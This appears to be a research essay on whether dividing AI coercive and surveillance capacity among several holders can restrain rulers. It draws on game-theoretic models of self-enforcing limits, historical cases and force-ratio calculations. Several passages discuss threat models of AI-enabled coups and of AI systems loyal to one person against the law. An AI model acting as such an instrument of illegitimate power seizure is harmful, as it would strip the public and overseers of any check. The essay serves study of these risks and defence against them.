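# Can spreading AI coercive and surveillance capacity across several actors limit concentrated power?

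## What is to be balanced, and what it is meant to limit

One old way to keep those who command soldiers and police from ruling as they please is to divide the means of force, so that anyone who tries to rule alone faces others who can resist. Police forces and governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, search video and sift personal data, and some researchers expect later systems to do most of the work of soldiers, officers and officials. A government, firm or small group that controlled the best of those systems might no longer need many people's consent to rule. The proposed safeguard is to apply the old idea to AI by dividing control of the systems among several actors.

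The claim is that if several actors control AI capacity for coercion and surveillance, and none of them can overpower the coalition that would form against it, then each of them, including the government, will obey limits on its power that it could otherwise break.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, comes close to this claim. It argues that a small group would struggle to take over a country where everyone had the same powerful AI, because the various actors could keep each other in check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which surveys many challenges that very fast AI progress could bring, similarly proposes preventing extreme concentration of power by putting data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain in many democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available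 to many parties. The claim as stated above is stronger than either, since a country can avoid coups and still have a government that regularly breaks its own rules.

### The terms

Coercive capacity is the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it, and it includes weapons, policing and cyberattack. Surveillance capacity is the ability to collect information on people or organisations and draw usable conclusions from it. A police department with ten thousand cameras and nobody to watch the footage has very little surveillance capacity, but AI can supply the missing analysis. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, points out that software now lets a department monitor a large area without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of video. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues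 in which language models identified, at scale, who had written supposedly anonymous text.

In practice, surveillance and coercion are used together. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave each resident a coloured health code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how, in 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. A red code is only information until someone at the station stops the person carrying it.

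A holder is any actor (a government, branch, agency, firm or civic body) that controls some AI coercive or surveillance capacity. Flock Safety, a private American company whose licence-plate cameras serve neighbourhoods and businesses, is one of six cases in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. If a company of this kind runs the network and a customer searches it, control can be hard to assign. A workable test is which of them could stop or redirect the use over the other's objection, and sometimes both could. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds AI itself as a fourth actor beside the people, the state and enterprises, each checking the rest. The balance claim does not need this fourth actor, because it treats AI as something that holders control.

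Power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can impose decisions that no one else can block or reverse. A full definition also includes the people subject to that power. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes a world where a few people make all the important decisions about the future. She observes that capturing even the most powerful government would fall short of this, since no single institution makes all those decisions today. A general who takes one country, and whom nobody can dislodge, has concentrated power only in that country. Tokson applies the same worry to a single town and its sheriff.

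Limited government means that the holders of power are in practice bound by rules they cannot change alone. A mild king who follows the law by choice but could repeal it alone does not run a limited government. A balance of power does not guarantee limited government either. Suppose four warlords divide a country and none of them can beat the other three. Each can still do what he likes to the villagers in his own territory. A balance protects people outside it only if some holder of power has a reason to fight for them or for the rules that protect them. Advocates of spreading AI capacity tend to give this condition little attention.

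### Three things a balance is not

A balance does not require equality. Suppose one holder has 40 units of force and three others have 20 each. Together the three have 60 and can stop the strongest, provided all three act. If one stays neutral, the sides are tied at 40, and if the strongest wins one over, it leads by 60 to 40. Real forces do not add up this neatly, but the balance still depends on the coalition that would actually form, which may be much smaller than the largest possible one. Equality does not guarantee a balance either, because two identical arsenals provide none if whoever strikes first destroys the other.

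Legal separation of powers is different again, because a court can have full authority to strike down a president's actions but no police, soldiers or budget of its own. If the president ignores a ruling, the court can't enforce it. Its authority has effect only so far as people with force defer to it. This dependence also restrains the court. Forethought judges that the military would be unlikely to go along with a supreme court that baselessly claimed legislative and executive power for itself. James Madison called limits that exist only on paper "parchment barriers". Tokson applies the same concern to police robots, writing that the right to protest matters little if they attack or arrest anyone who uses it.

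The claim also does not imply that everyone should have every capability. If each household in a country owned a camera drone and a hacking program while a single ministry owned every armed vehicle, ownership would be highly decentralised, but the households still could not stop the ministry. If the households had weapons that could kill thousands, no one could rule them, but no one would be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the result depends on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, and who holds authority in practice. Even Forethought, which favours sharing most AI capabilities broadly, would keep military ones out of general circulation and have several government bodies oversee them.

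### Why rulers have needed many people

Every ruler has depended on other people to carry the rifles, staff the prisons, keep the registers and earn the income that pays for it all, and any of these people can stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) attributes much of what citizens get from their states to this dependence. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance, and a totalitarian state still needs people to work in its security services. The paper's closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. Governments that don't need their citizens' taxes tend to answer to them less, and can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. Oil states differ from others in many other ways, so the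 comparison is suggestive at best.

The number of people a ruler needs has changed with weapons. On one standard account, retold in the forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, the heavily trained armoured horseman suited autocracies, and gunpowder then moved the advantage back to massed manpower, so a knight in his castle could no longer count on putting down a peasant revolt. But that number is easy to overstate, because a ruler needs the active help of some people and only the inaction of many more. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

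A leader who relies on soldiers to use force can't be sure they will. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. Tokson describes an opposition spokeswoman who grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and the soldier backed down.

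By contrast, Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Iran's regime survived the largest protests since 1979, which reached all 31 provinces in January 2026, by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The death toll may have passed thirty thousand. The foreign fighters presumably had fewer relatives in the crowd, which may have made them less likely to refuse to shoot. Human refusal was never a dependable limit, because rulers found ways around it long before they had AI.

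### How automation could remove the limit

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which a security apparatus (police, intelligence services and army) ties a government to its population. If a government antagonises its forces, or does too much harm to the people from whom it recruits them, the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, whether as whole organisations or as individual officers. Revolution is the last resort if both fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these checks at once. The sequence below combines their argument with Tokson's points.

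1. A government automates parts of its forces and its administration for ordinary reasons. Rival states are doing it, and machines may cost less than staff. AI systems under firm control also do not build power bases of their own, as officials and generals do.
2. The number of people whose help a commander needs goes down. At the extreme, Tokson writes, one person in control of an automated police force could dominate an area without any human allies.
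3. Orders stop passing through people who might refuse them, delay them or leak them to a newspaper.
4. Harm to the public is no longer harm to the soldiers' own families and neighbours, so cruelty towards the one does not cost the government the other.
5. AI-run businesses supply a growing share of tax revenue, and strikes and tax resistance lose their bite.
6. Surveillance picks out organisers early, and the government breaks up unrest before it grows large enough to matter.

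By the end of this process, the population may still have its constitution and its vote, but it has very little left to withhold. This can happen without anyone planning a tyranny. A coup may not even require full automation, since a few battalions have been enough in the past and a partly automated army could be too.

The third step is the weakest, because it depends on what people build the machines to do. Forethought wants military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it fears singular loyalty, where a system obeys one person or small group even against the law. An automated army would also need engineers, mechanics and suppliers, who could refuse too, although there would be far fewer of them. The whole argument is based on reasoning about incentives, and no state has gone through the sequence.

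Still, if the steps are even roughly right, they explain why anyone would want to spread AI capacity. Once the public can no longer stop a ruler by withholding its help, only force and information held by others can. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this kind of remedy. They consider the objection that the state, the economy and culture might restrain one another, and answer that influence between such systems can do harm as readily as good, since a company strong enough to restrain a government is also strong enough to make it serve the company's interests. Their reply does not show that a balance must fail, but it does bring back the problem of the four warlords, because holders that no longer need the public could check one another and still leave the public out.

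### Who holds what in late 2026

Police forces have gone furthest in openly using AI for surveillance and coercion. Tokson's May 2025 survey cites estimates that over half of the world's surveillance cameras are in China, many of them with facial recognition. Chinese police robots patrol public places and follow wanted people until officers arrive, and some models knock suspects over or fire a net at them. In the United States, Chicago and New York run integrated networks of thousands or tens of thousands of AI cameras, hundreds of state and local agencies use facial recognition, and several cities have bought robot dogs. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) also describes the monitoring of social media accounts to track immigrants, dissidents, journalists and protesters.

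Armed forces and intelligence agencies disclose less. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military AI was built only to follow instructions, that its human operators were responsible for its legality, and that autonomous systems were not yet common enough for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them.

The frontier AI firms, the few companies that develop the most capable models, are unusual holders of this capacity because they use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought found in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all American, had ever led a demanding science benchmark. Such firms can attach conditions to what they sell a government. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* notes that Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance covered only surveillance inside the United States,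 and expresses doubt that contract terms would hold in any case. Surveillance vendors include Flock Safety, with its licence-plate cameras, and large platforms such as Alibaba, which helped run China's health codes and must file details of its recommendation algorithms with the state. Not every firm with surveillance capacity could use it against a government.

Civic groups hold the least of this capacity. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. A Russian activist identified by the Moscow metro's cameras won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) sets out a research agenda for giving citizens technical tools of resistance, but most of that capacity does not exist yet.

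The larger fears, armies that need no soldiers and systems that predict unrest across a whole population, are still forecasts. Forethought said in 2025 that its coup scenarios required AI much more advanced than existed then, but that judgement should be rechecked before it is applied to late 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian are sceptical about prediction because false alarms would far outnumber real threats. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They conclude that no gain in computing power can change this arithmetic, which seems too strong, since at 99.99 per cent the false alarms drop to about 100. Their argument also relies on backlash from people wrongly accused, and a ruler whose forces cannot refuse orders has less to fear from that. For systems now in use,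 however, they rightly distinguish between confirming a known suspect's identity, which AI does fairly reliably, and finding unknown opponents among millions of people, which it does much less reliably.

### What the claim needs

Holders this uneven can limit one another only if four conditions are all met.

Other actors have to see the violation. When Forethought published its study, no rule required AI companies to disclose what their internal models could do, so a firm could have gained a dangerous lead without outsiders knowing. The actors who see the violation then have to be willing and able to coordinate. The coalition of 60 against 40 fails if one member decides to wait or concludes that the villagers are not its concern. Finally, their combined capacity has to be enough to stop the violator. Protesters with laser pointers will not stop an army, even if they are numerous, brave and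 united.

Finally, the others have to be independent of the violator in their money, legal position and software. Suppose a government buys its military robots from several manufacturers so that no single one can betray it. Forethought points out that if all the manufacturers use AI from the same developer, that developer might still subvert every robot. The manufacturers would then count as a single holder for the purposes of a balance.

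## How limits on a ruler can enforce themselves

Political scientists have long studied how several actors come to act together against a ruler. A constitution has no force of its own, so when a ruler with an army obeys it, the usual reason is that he expects other people to respond to a breach in a way that would leave him worse off than obeying. A limit he keeps for this reason is self-enforcing. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) uses a small game to show when other people respond this way and when they do nothing.

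### One ruler and two groups

The players are a ruler and two groups of citizens, here called merchants and farmers. The ruler moves first. He can respect the rights of both groups or transgress against one or both, for instance by seizing property. Each group then chooses whether to challenge him or acquiesce, without knowing the other's choice. The ruler can survive with the support of one group but falls if both challenge him. A group that challenges him loses something whether or not the challenge succeeds.

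The numbers in the table are illustrative, not Weingast's. Each group has 10 when the ruler respects its rights. A seizure takes 4 from the victim, of which the ruler keeps 3 and 1 is wasted. Holding office is worth 2 to the ruler. A group loses 1 by challenging the ruler, and if both groups challenge, the ruler loses office and the victims recover their property.

| What the ruler does | Who challenges | Ruler | Merchants | Farmers |
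|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | Nobody | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Robs the farmers | Nobody | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Robs the farmers | Farmers only | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Robs the farmers | Merchants only | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Robs the farmers | Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Robs both groups | Nobody | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Robs both groups | Farmers only | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Robs both groups | Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the ruler robs only the farmers. The merchants get 10 if they do nothing and 9 if they challenge the ruler, whatever the farmers do, so they do nothing. The farmers expect this, and challenging alone would leave them with 5 instead of 6, so they give in too. The ruler ends up with 5 instead of 2. This is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, and it holds even if the merchants dislike the ruler.

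Robbing both groups is riskier for the ruler. If each group expects the other to challenge him, both will, since each gets 9 by challenging and 6 by staying at home, and he loses power. If each expects the other to stay at home, challenging would bring it only 5, so both stay at home and he ends up with 8. He can avoid this risk by robbing only one group, which is safe, and he can make it safer still by sharing the proceeds. If he robs the farmers and gives the merchants 1 of the 3 he took, the merchants have 11, and joining the farmers would leave them 2 worse off.

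So if the players meet only once, the ruler breaks the rules. Repetition can change this, because the merchants may need the farmers later. Suppose both groups challenge every seizure, whoever the victim is, but never again help a group that once stayed at home. Merchants who stay at home now save 1 this year, but the ruler can rob them every year afterwards, and they lose 4 each time. If a group gives next year's payoff *d* times the weight of this year's, those later losses are worth 4*d*/(1 − *d*) today. This is more than 1 whenever *d* is above 0.2, so even rather short-sighted merchants would help.

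A bribe makes merchants less likely to resist the ruler. Merchants who receive 1 for staying at home gain 2 this year, so they will refuse only if *d* is above one third. The ruler can offer at most 3 without ending up poorer than if he had behaved, and merchants will refuse that only if *d* is above one half. If both groups are at least that patient and both expect the rule to hold, the ruler robs nobody and neither group ever has to fight.

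Patience makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. At any value of *d* there is also an equilibrium in which the ruler robs the farmers every year and the merchants do nothing. If the merchants expect the favours to continue, and do not expect the farmers ever to repay their help, they have no reason to help first. Weingast describes policing rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries that citizens find hard to resolve without a central organiser. A ruler who harms one group and favours another exploits that asymmetry, and he can do so for a long time even when most of the country would be better off without him.

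### What an agreed line adds

Groups that want to support each other can still fail to do so because they disagree about what counts as a violation. For example, a ruler might impose an emergency grain levy that farmers call theft but merchants think a government at war is entitled to. The farmers then can't count on the merchants' support, and may not give theirs the next time the merchants see a new customs duty as theft.

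A constitution can help by stating in advance what counts as a violation, such as any tax imposed without a vote of the assembly. The line need not be either group's favourite, but both must know it, and each must know that the other knows it. Game theorists call such a solution a focal point, after Thomas Schelling's observation that people who must make matching choices without talking tend to pick whatever stands out. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, the economist Myerson argues that the foundations of political institutions can be understood as ways of settling on one equilibrium among several.

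Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply the idea to law in general. They argue that ordinary people can punish violations themselves, by withdrawing cooperation or damaging the violator's reputation, as long as they share a scheme for deciding what deserves punishment. Their model predicts that this works only if the institution that announces the scheme has qualities such as clarity, stability and openness. A vague rule fails because people cannot predict how others will read it. Vague limits on AI surveillance could fail for the same reason. Two agencies can both detect a breach of "no face searches at demonstrations without a judge's order", but they could disagree about whether a search was "proportionate".

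Officials, as well as citizens, can coordinate to enforce a limit on a ruler. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, study the administrators a government asks to carry out a rights violation. An official who refuses alone will probably lose his job, but if the rest of his department refuses too, they may stop the policy. Officials can better predict what their colleagues will do if everyone knows the gist of human rights law and knows that everyone else knows it. Dragu and Polborn conclude that publicizing such laws can itself improve a government's compliance.

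Regularly scheduled elections give citizens a shared way to tell when a ruler has broken the rules. In James Fearon's theory of self-enforcing democracy, published in 2011, each citizen sees only a little of how the government performs and cannot tell how many others are dissatisfied. An election combines these private judgements into a public vote count. The fixed date matters as much as the count, because the whole country notices at the same time if a ruler cancels the election or openly rigs it. Quiet fraud is a greater threat to this mechanism because people may never agree that it happened.

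### England after 1688

Weingast applies his game to England's Glorious Revolution, the best-known historical case, and the events fit it closely. In the early 1680s Charles II rewrote the charters of English towns to drive his Whig opponents out of local office, and the Tories, who supported the Crown, let him. His brother James II then used similar methods against the Tories. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. James had the larger army, but several of its senior officers changed sides and he fled without fighting a major battle.

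Douglass North and Weingast had already used the same revolution, in 1989, to explain how a state becomes able to borrow. In the abstract of their article, reprinted in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they stress that a rule has very different effects when the sovereign can readily revise it than when he cannot. The Stuart kings had forced loans on their subjects, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to many of his creditors. After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to tax, and many of his lenders sat in Parliament. The threat to remove a king who broke the arrangement was believable, because the English had executed one king in 1649 and driven out another in 1688.

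North and Weingast cite the lenders' response as evidence. Government debt grew many times over within a decade, and the interest lenders demanded eventually fell a long way. Lenders would hardly have lent so much if they had still expected the Crown to default at will.

Historians have questioned how much of this the constitution explains. England was at war with France from 1689 and had to borrow, whatever its institutions. Parliament also voted far heavier taxes, and a government with a large, steady income is safer to lend to under any constitution. The timing fits poorly too, because interest rates stayed high through the 1690s and fell substantially only decades later. Lenders clearly trusted the English state more by the middle of the eighteenth century than they had trusted the Stuarts, but the borrowing record cannot separate the effect of the new limits on the king from that of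 the new taxes.

The settlement stopped the king from acting alone, but it did not protect people whom neither the Whigs nor the Tories needed. After 1688, parliaments followed proper procedure in passing harsh new penal laws against Catholics in England and Ireland. England is not a typical case either. Mittal and Weingast, in research that PolicyEd also presents, find that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

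### Why a ruler may want supporters who can depose him

Weingast's ruler accepts limits because he has no better choice. Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) gives a reason why an ambitious leader might seek them.

Suppose a claimant to a throne needs twenty captains to win it and promises each of them an estate. The captains know before they enlist that he could keep the estates for himself once he has won. If only the captain he cheats would leave, the new king would save an estate and lose a twentieth of his support, which he may find worthwhile. But if the captains meet regularly at court, share what they know, and will all desert him if he cheats any one of them, he would risk the throne by withholding a single estate. This makes his promise credible, so he can recruit captains whom a rival with no such court cannot. Myerson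 argues that leaders constrained in this way can therefore outcompete absolute ones.

This limit operates within the ruling group and does nothing for the peasants on the estates. It also depends on the captains being able to talk to one another without some of them conspiring against the others. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, describes how elites must deter the state from abusing its power while relying on that same power to discipline defectors among themselves. AI firms could face a similar difficulty, since a firm that wants to restrain a government may also need that government's courts and police to stop a rival from stealing its models.

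### Limits that run on ambition

In *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, Bandeira (2024) lists Fearon, Myerson, North and Weingast among the theorists who argue that institutions help people act together against a ruler who transgresses. But he argues that even if citizens could coordinate perfectly, punishment after the fact would not be enough to restrain a powerful leader, so someone has to oppose him before the transgression is complete.

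In this model, a leader announces a tax, citizens decide how much to produce, and the leader is then tempted to raise the tax on what they have already made. If he has summoned a legislature, he needs a certain share of its votes to raise it. He can bribe members, and if he loses the vote, he can ignore it and repress everyone who opposed him. The cost of repression stays the same or rises as the opposition grows. If he does raise the tax, he and his allies lose their places at the end of the period, and a surviving opponent takes over his position and its revenue. The legislators care only about their own income, and they resist the increase for the chance of replacing him.

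The voting rule then determines how hard it is for a leader to get past the legislators. In a legislature of nine under simple majority, he must bribe five members to pass his tax, and it takes five to block it. If one vote were enough to pass a measure, he would need to bribe only one. Under unanimity, a single member can block the tax, so if the other eight have gone along, he has only one person to repress. The number needed to pass and the number needed to block always add up to ten in this legislature, so raising one lowers the other. Majority and moderate supermajority rules keep both reasonably high. Bandeira also finds that secret voting weakens the constraint, because citizens need to monitor how legislators vote, and that even a well-designed constitution can fail where productivity is low or the political class is weak.

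The result bears on proposals to require several bodies to approve the use of a powerful AI system. A rule that nine bodies must all agree is weak if the leader can override a refusal by removing whoever refused. It is much stronger if the system cannot run without nine separate cryptographic keys, because locking up a keyholder does not give the leader the key, though he might still extract it by threats. In Bandeira's model, the leader can always carry out the forbidden act if he accepts the consequences of repression, but a technical lock might make some acts impossible even then.

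### Adding force to the game

In Weingast's game, the two groups win whenever both challenge the ruler. Real challengers also need enough combined force. For example, if a ruler has 10 units of force and three groups have 3, 4 and 5, the three groups together have 12 and win. Any two of them have at most 9, so the ruler wins if even one group stays out.

An advantage of needing all three groups is that none can assume the others will manage without it. But the arrangement is fragile. If each group is 90 per cent likely to turn up, and their decisions are independent, all three turn up only about 73 per cent of the time. The ruler also needs to win over only one group. Whether he can do so depends on what the other two can offer that group to stay, which has to be worked out with a model of coalitions.

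A fourth group with no force, say migrant workers, is in a worse position. The other three will never need the migrants' help to win, so the bargain that made merchants defend farmers gives nobody a reason to defend the migrants. The three might still act out of principle, or because they expect the ruler to do to them later whatever he gets away with now. If the agreed line forbids detaining anyone without trial, ignoring a violation against migrants makes the protection less certain for everyone else. But if the line protects only citizens, the ruler can detain migrants without crossing it.

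### What AI does to the challengers' strength

All these theories assume that a ruler needs other people as soldiers, supporters or producers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what would happen if that stopped being true. He argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between capital and labour, and that a country's military power would no longer depend on its population size. Elites would then have an incentive to reverse reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, a bad outcome that deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and he accepts that AI may resemble earlier waves of automation.

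In the example with three groups, the simplest effect of automation is to raise the ruler's strength from 10 to 13, so the coalition of 12 can no longer win. But automation can also weaken the coalition without increasing the ruler's nominal strength. Suppose that 3 of his original 10 units are soldiers recruited from the group that holds 4, and that they will change sides if he attacks their families. He then has 7 units against 15, and the coalition could lose its strongest member and still win by 10 to 7. If machines of equal strength replace those soldiers, he can use all 10 units, and the coalition of 12 needs every group to win. James II lost his throne largely because of the kind of defection that this replacement would prevent.

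None of this happens if the groups automate at the same pace as the ruler. If every number doubles, the contest is 20 against 24 and the same side wins. The outcome depends on the ruler's lead, and the largest lead the coalition can survive has to be calculated separately.

### Whom the ruler still needs

Weingast's earlier paper *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* sorts a population by how much a regime needs its support. The core constituency consists of groups the regime can rarely survive without, and marginal supporters provide the rest of the support it needs. Inframarginal supporters also back the regime, but it can ignore their interests because it would survive without them. Everyone else is outside its constituency, and the regime typically taxes them and owes them nothing. Weingast argues that in most non-liberal states, only groups necessary for the regime's survival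 have the political power to protect themselves. He was writing in 1994 about economic reform in developing countries, but the scheme fits automation well. Infantrymen, tax inspectors and factory workers could lose influence by moving from the core to the inframarginal category, even if they didn't change their opinions or break any law.

Some people would become more necessary, such as those who run the data centres or maintain the models. They would be like the captains in Myerson's story, and a ruler might have to accept limits on his power to keep their support. But there would be few of them, which would make them easier to pay and watch. Carvalho also expects security concerns to turn the leading AI companies into public-private partnerships inside the security state, so the holders of AI capacity best placed to restrain the government would already be part of it. And if a leader could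 win power with machines instead of supporters who expect rewards, he would not need to make his promises credible, and constitutional leaders would lose their competitive advantage.

Producers also have leverage over a ruler, because he wants what they make. *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (Aldashev and Zanarone, 2014) models a ruler who has all the force in his territory. A worker produces something for an employer, who has promised to pay. The ruler can punish the employer for breaking that promise, or he can rob them both. All that restrains him is that they will stop producing for good if he robs them.

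For the case in which the ruler does not punish broken contracts, they derive the condition under which all three keep cooperating:

(1 + ψ) × C ≤ (V − C) / r

Here C is the cost of the worker's effort, V is the value it produces, r is the rate at which everyone discounts the future, and ψ (psi) is the share of income the ruler can seize. If the effort costs 10 and produces 14, and the discount rate is 25 per cent, the right-hand side is 16. If the ruler can seize at most half of people's income, the left-hand side is 15 and cooperation lasts. If he can seize everything, the left-hand side is 20 and production collapses.

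Aldashev and Zanarone find that better coercion technology shifts societies from private enforcement, in which people stop dealing with cheats, to enforcement by the state. They do not discuss AI, and their model does not show that better coercion technology makes rulers worse. Because the people in the model are defenceless, the ruler can rob them with little effort from the start, so better technology makes punishing cheats easier but adds little to the ruler's power to steal. In cross-country data, they also find that better contract enforcement goes with economic development only where something sufficiently limits the ruler's power to expropriate.

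Their model still leaves two ways for AI to loosen the restraint. Software that traces bank accounts, property and movements could raise ψ by leaving people fewer places to hide what they earn. And if machines did most of the producing, a ruler with all the force would no longer depend on people's work, which was the only thing restraining him.

### Whether the challengers can still act together

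Merchants help farmers because they may need the farmers' help in a later year. Automation could end this exchange by making the ruler too strong for any coalition. If everyone knows this is coming, then in the last year when the groups could still win, the farmers have no future help to offer, and the merchants have no reason to give up 1 for their sake. A known deadline could also give the merchants more reason to fight. If removing the ruler now would stop the automation or put it under shared control, they would be protecting their own future and would have far more at stake than in an ordinary year. But they would have to see the deadline coming and disbelieve the ruler's assurance that he will keep favouring them.

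The agreed line works best when everyone sees the ruler cross it at once, but AI allows a government to act against people one at a time. In Henan, red health codes reportedly stopped the bank depositors from travelling, but not other residents. A curfew would have affected the whole city, and everyone would have known that everyone else was affected. Individual restrictions leave each person wondering whether the cause is a policy or a mistake. The king has the same advantage when he cheats his captains separately, before they can talk to each other.

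Automation also reduces the number of officials on whom Dragu and Polborn's mechanism depends. When software issues the travel bans, no officials are left trying to guess whether their colleagues will refuse. AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought proposes for the military, could restore part of this check. But fifty copies of one model refusing is closer to a single decision than to the fifty that officials would make, and whoever controls the model may be able to change that decision.

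Surveillance makes it harder for groups to coordinate even before the government arrests any organisers. People who suspect that the government reads their messages are less willing to say what they think, so each group underestimates how many others would join. We would need evidence from outside the game to know how strongly this deters people in practice.

The same technology could help the challengers. Software can compare thousands of arrest records, contracts and court filings and show that apparently separate mistakes follow a pattern, which gives scattered victims a common grievance. Automatic translation could let groups without a shared language agree within days on a line the ruler must not cross. A government could respond by forging announcements that one of the groups has already settled with it. In the example with three groups, one believable forgery might be enough, because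 each group knows that no two of them can win without the third. Groups that want to rely on one another therefore need to set up, before the ruler crosses the line, a way to confirm each other's commitments that the ruler cannot imitate or switch off.

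## How large a lead breaks a balance of force

Groups that can rely on one another will still lose if the ruler is stronger than all of them together. In *The Federalist 46* (1788), James Madison estimated how strong a ruler's army would have to be for that to happen. He was defending the proposed US constitution against critics who feared the federal government would one day use an army to put down the states.

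Madison assumed the critics' worst case, an army as large as the country could support and completely loyal to the federal government. He estimated that no country could keep more than one hundredth of its population in a standing army, which gave the United States at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed men, led by officers from their own ranks and directed by state governments. The army could match this militia only if each soldier were as effective as 17 to 20 militiamen.

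The estimate assumes that the militia turns up. If only a tenth of it had come, the army could have matched it with soldiers each worth two militiamen. Madison expected nearly all of it to come, because he thought an attack on the rights of the states would alarm all of them at once and their governments would plan a common resistance. He thought the peoples of Europe might be able to overthrow their kings with weapons alone, but he was far surer they could if they also had local governments to organise them. Even so, Madison and his allies did not want the states to hold the main force. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 25* that leaving the common defence to the separate states would be "oppressive to some States, dangerous to all".

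### What limits an army of machines

Population limited the size of Madison's army and also determined the size of the militia. Doubling the population would have doubled both the largest possible army and the militia, leaving their ratio unchanged. The federal government could not get around this limit by spending more, because every additional soldier had to come from the same population that fed the army and filled the militia.

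The size of a robot army depends on money, factories, chips and electricity, and a government can acquire more of each without having more citizens. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 once mass-produced. Computing power limits how many copies of an AI system can run. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a brain does. Madison's army of 25,000 could have matched the militia without better soldiers by adding 475,000 machines, each no better than a militiaman.

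The public could own machines too, but its strength would then depend on how many it owned and who controlled their software, and no longer on how many people it had.

### When numbers count twice

Madison's ratio of 17 to 20 assumes that one very good soldier can replace many ordinary ones. Whether this is true depends on how the two sides fight. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang 2009) compares two sets of equations for this, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Under the linear law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. For example, troops firing blindly into an area hit more people if more are standing there. Doubling soldiers' quality is then worth as much as doubling their number. Under the square law, everyone can aim at any enemy, so a side's losses depend only on how many people are shooting at it.

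Suppose 200 riflemen meet 100 equally good ones in the open. The larger side delivers twice the fire, and the fire it receives is spread over twice as many people. It is therefore four times as strong, and about 173 of its 200 would still be standing when the smaller side had nobody left. Under this square law, a force's effectiveness is the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number (Vandenbroucke, 2023, *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*). By this rule, Madison's soldiers would have to kill at roughly 280 to 400 times the rate of militiamen to make up for their small numbers.

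That figure applies only if the militia fights as one body. If thirteen equal state contingents arrived separately with the same weapons and the army met them one after another, the soldiers would need to be only 21 to 31 times as effective, one thirteenth of what they would need against the combined militia.

The square law also means that each member of a large coalition risks very little. Ten fighters against one equally strong opponent lose, on average, a twentieth of a fighter between them. Hwang examines a theory that the ability to kill at a distance therefore let early humans punish cheats at little risk to themselves. He finds that the advantage of large groups persists as long as the cheats are even slightly worse at acting together than the people punishing them. The same effect would reduce the risk that the merchants in Weingast's game take by helping the farmers. Hwang's condition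 might not hold against a ruler with an automated army, however, since machines under one command could act together better than any coalition.

Factories also count towards a holder's strength. Vandenbroucke adds a steady flow of new weapons to Lanchester's equations, and a simple version of this model reproduces both sides' ship losses in the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945 fairly well. In a hypothetical war between two holders, each machine destroys a tenth of an enemy machine per month. The first holder has 200 machines and no factory, and the second has 120 and builds 10 a month. In a long war, those 10 a month are worth 100 machines already in stock, so the second holder wins. But winning takes about two years, and the second holder's stock falls to 66 in the first year. The factory would add too few machines to affect a coup that lasts a weekend.

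### When three holders leave each other alone

Lanchester's equations describe combat between two sides, but when several actors hold force, they first have to form sides. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study how this happens in regimes where no rule stops some members of the ruling group from removing the others. In their 2008 model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest. The winners can then turn on each other in the same way. Members care most about surviving, and after that about having as large a share of power as possible.

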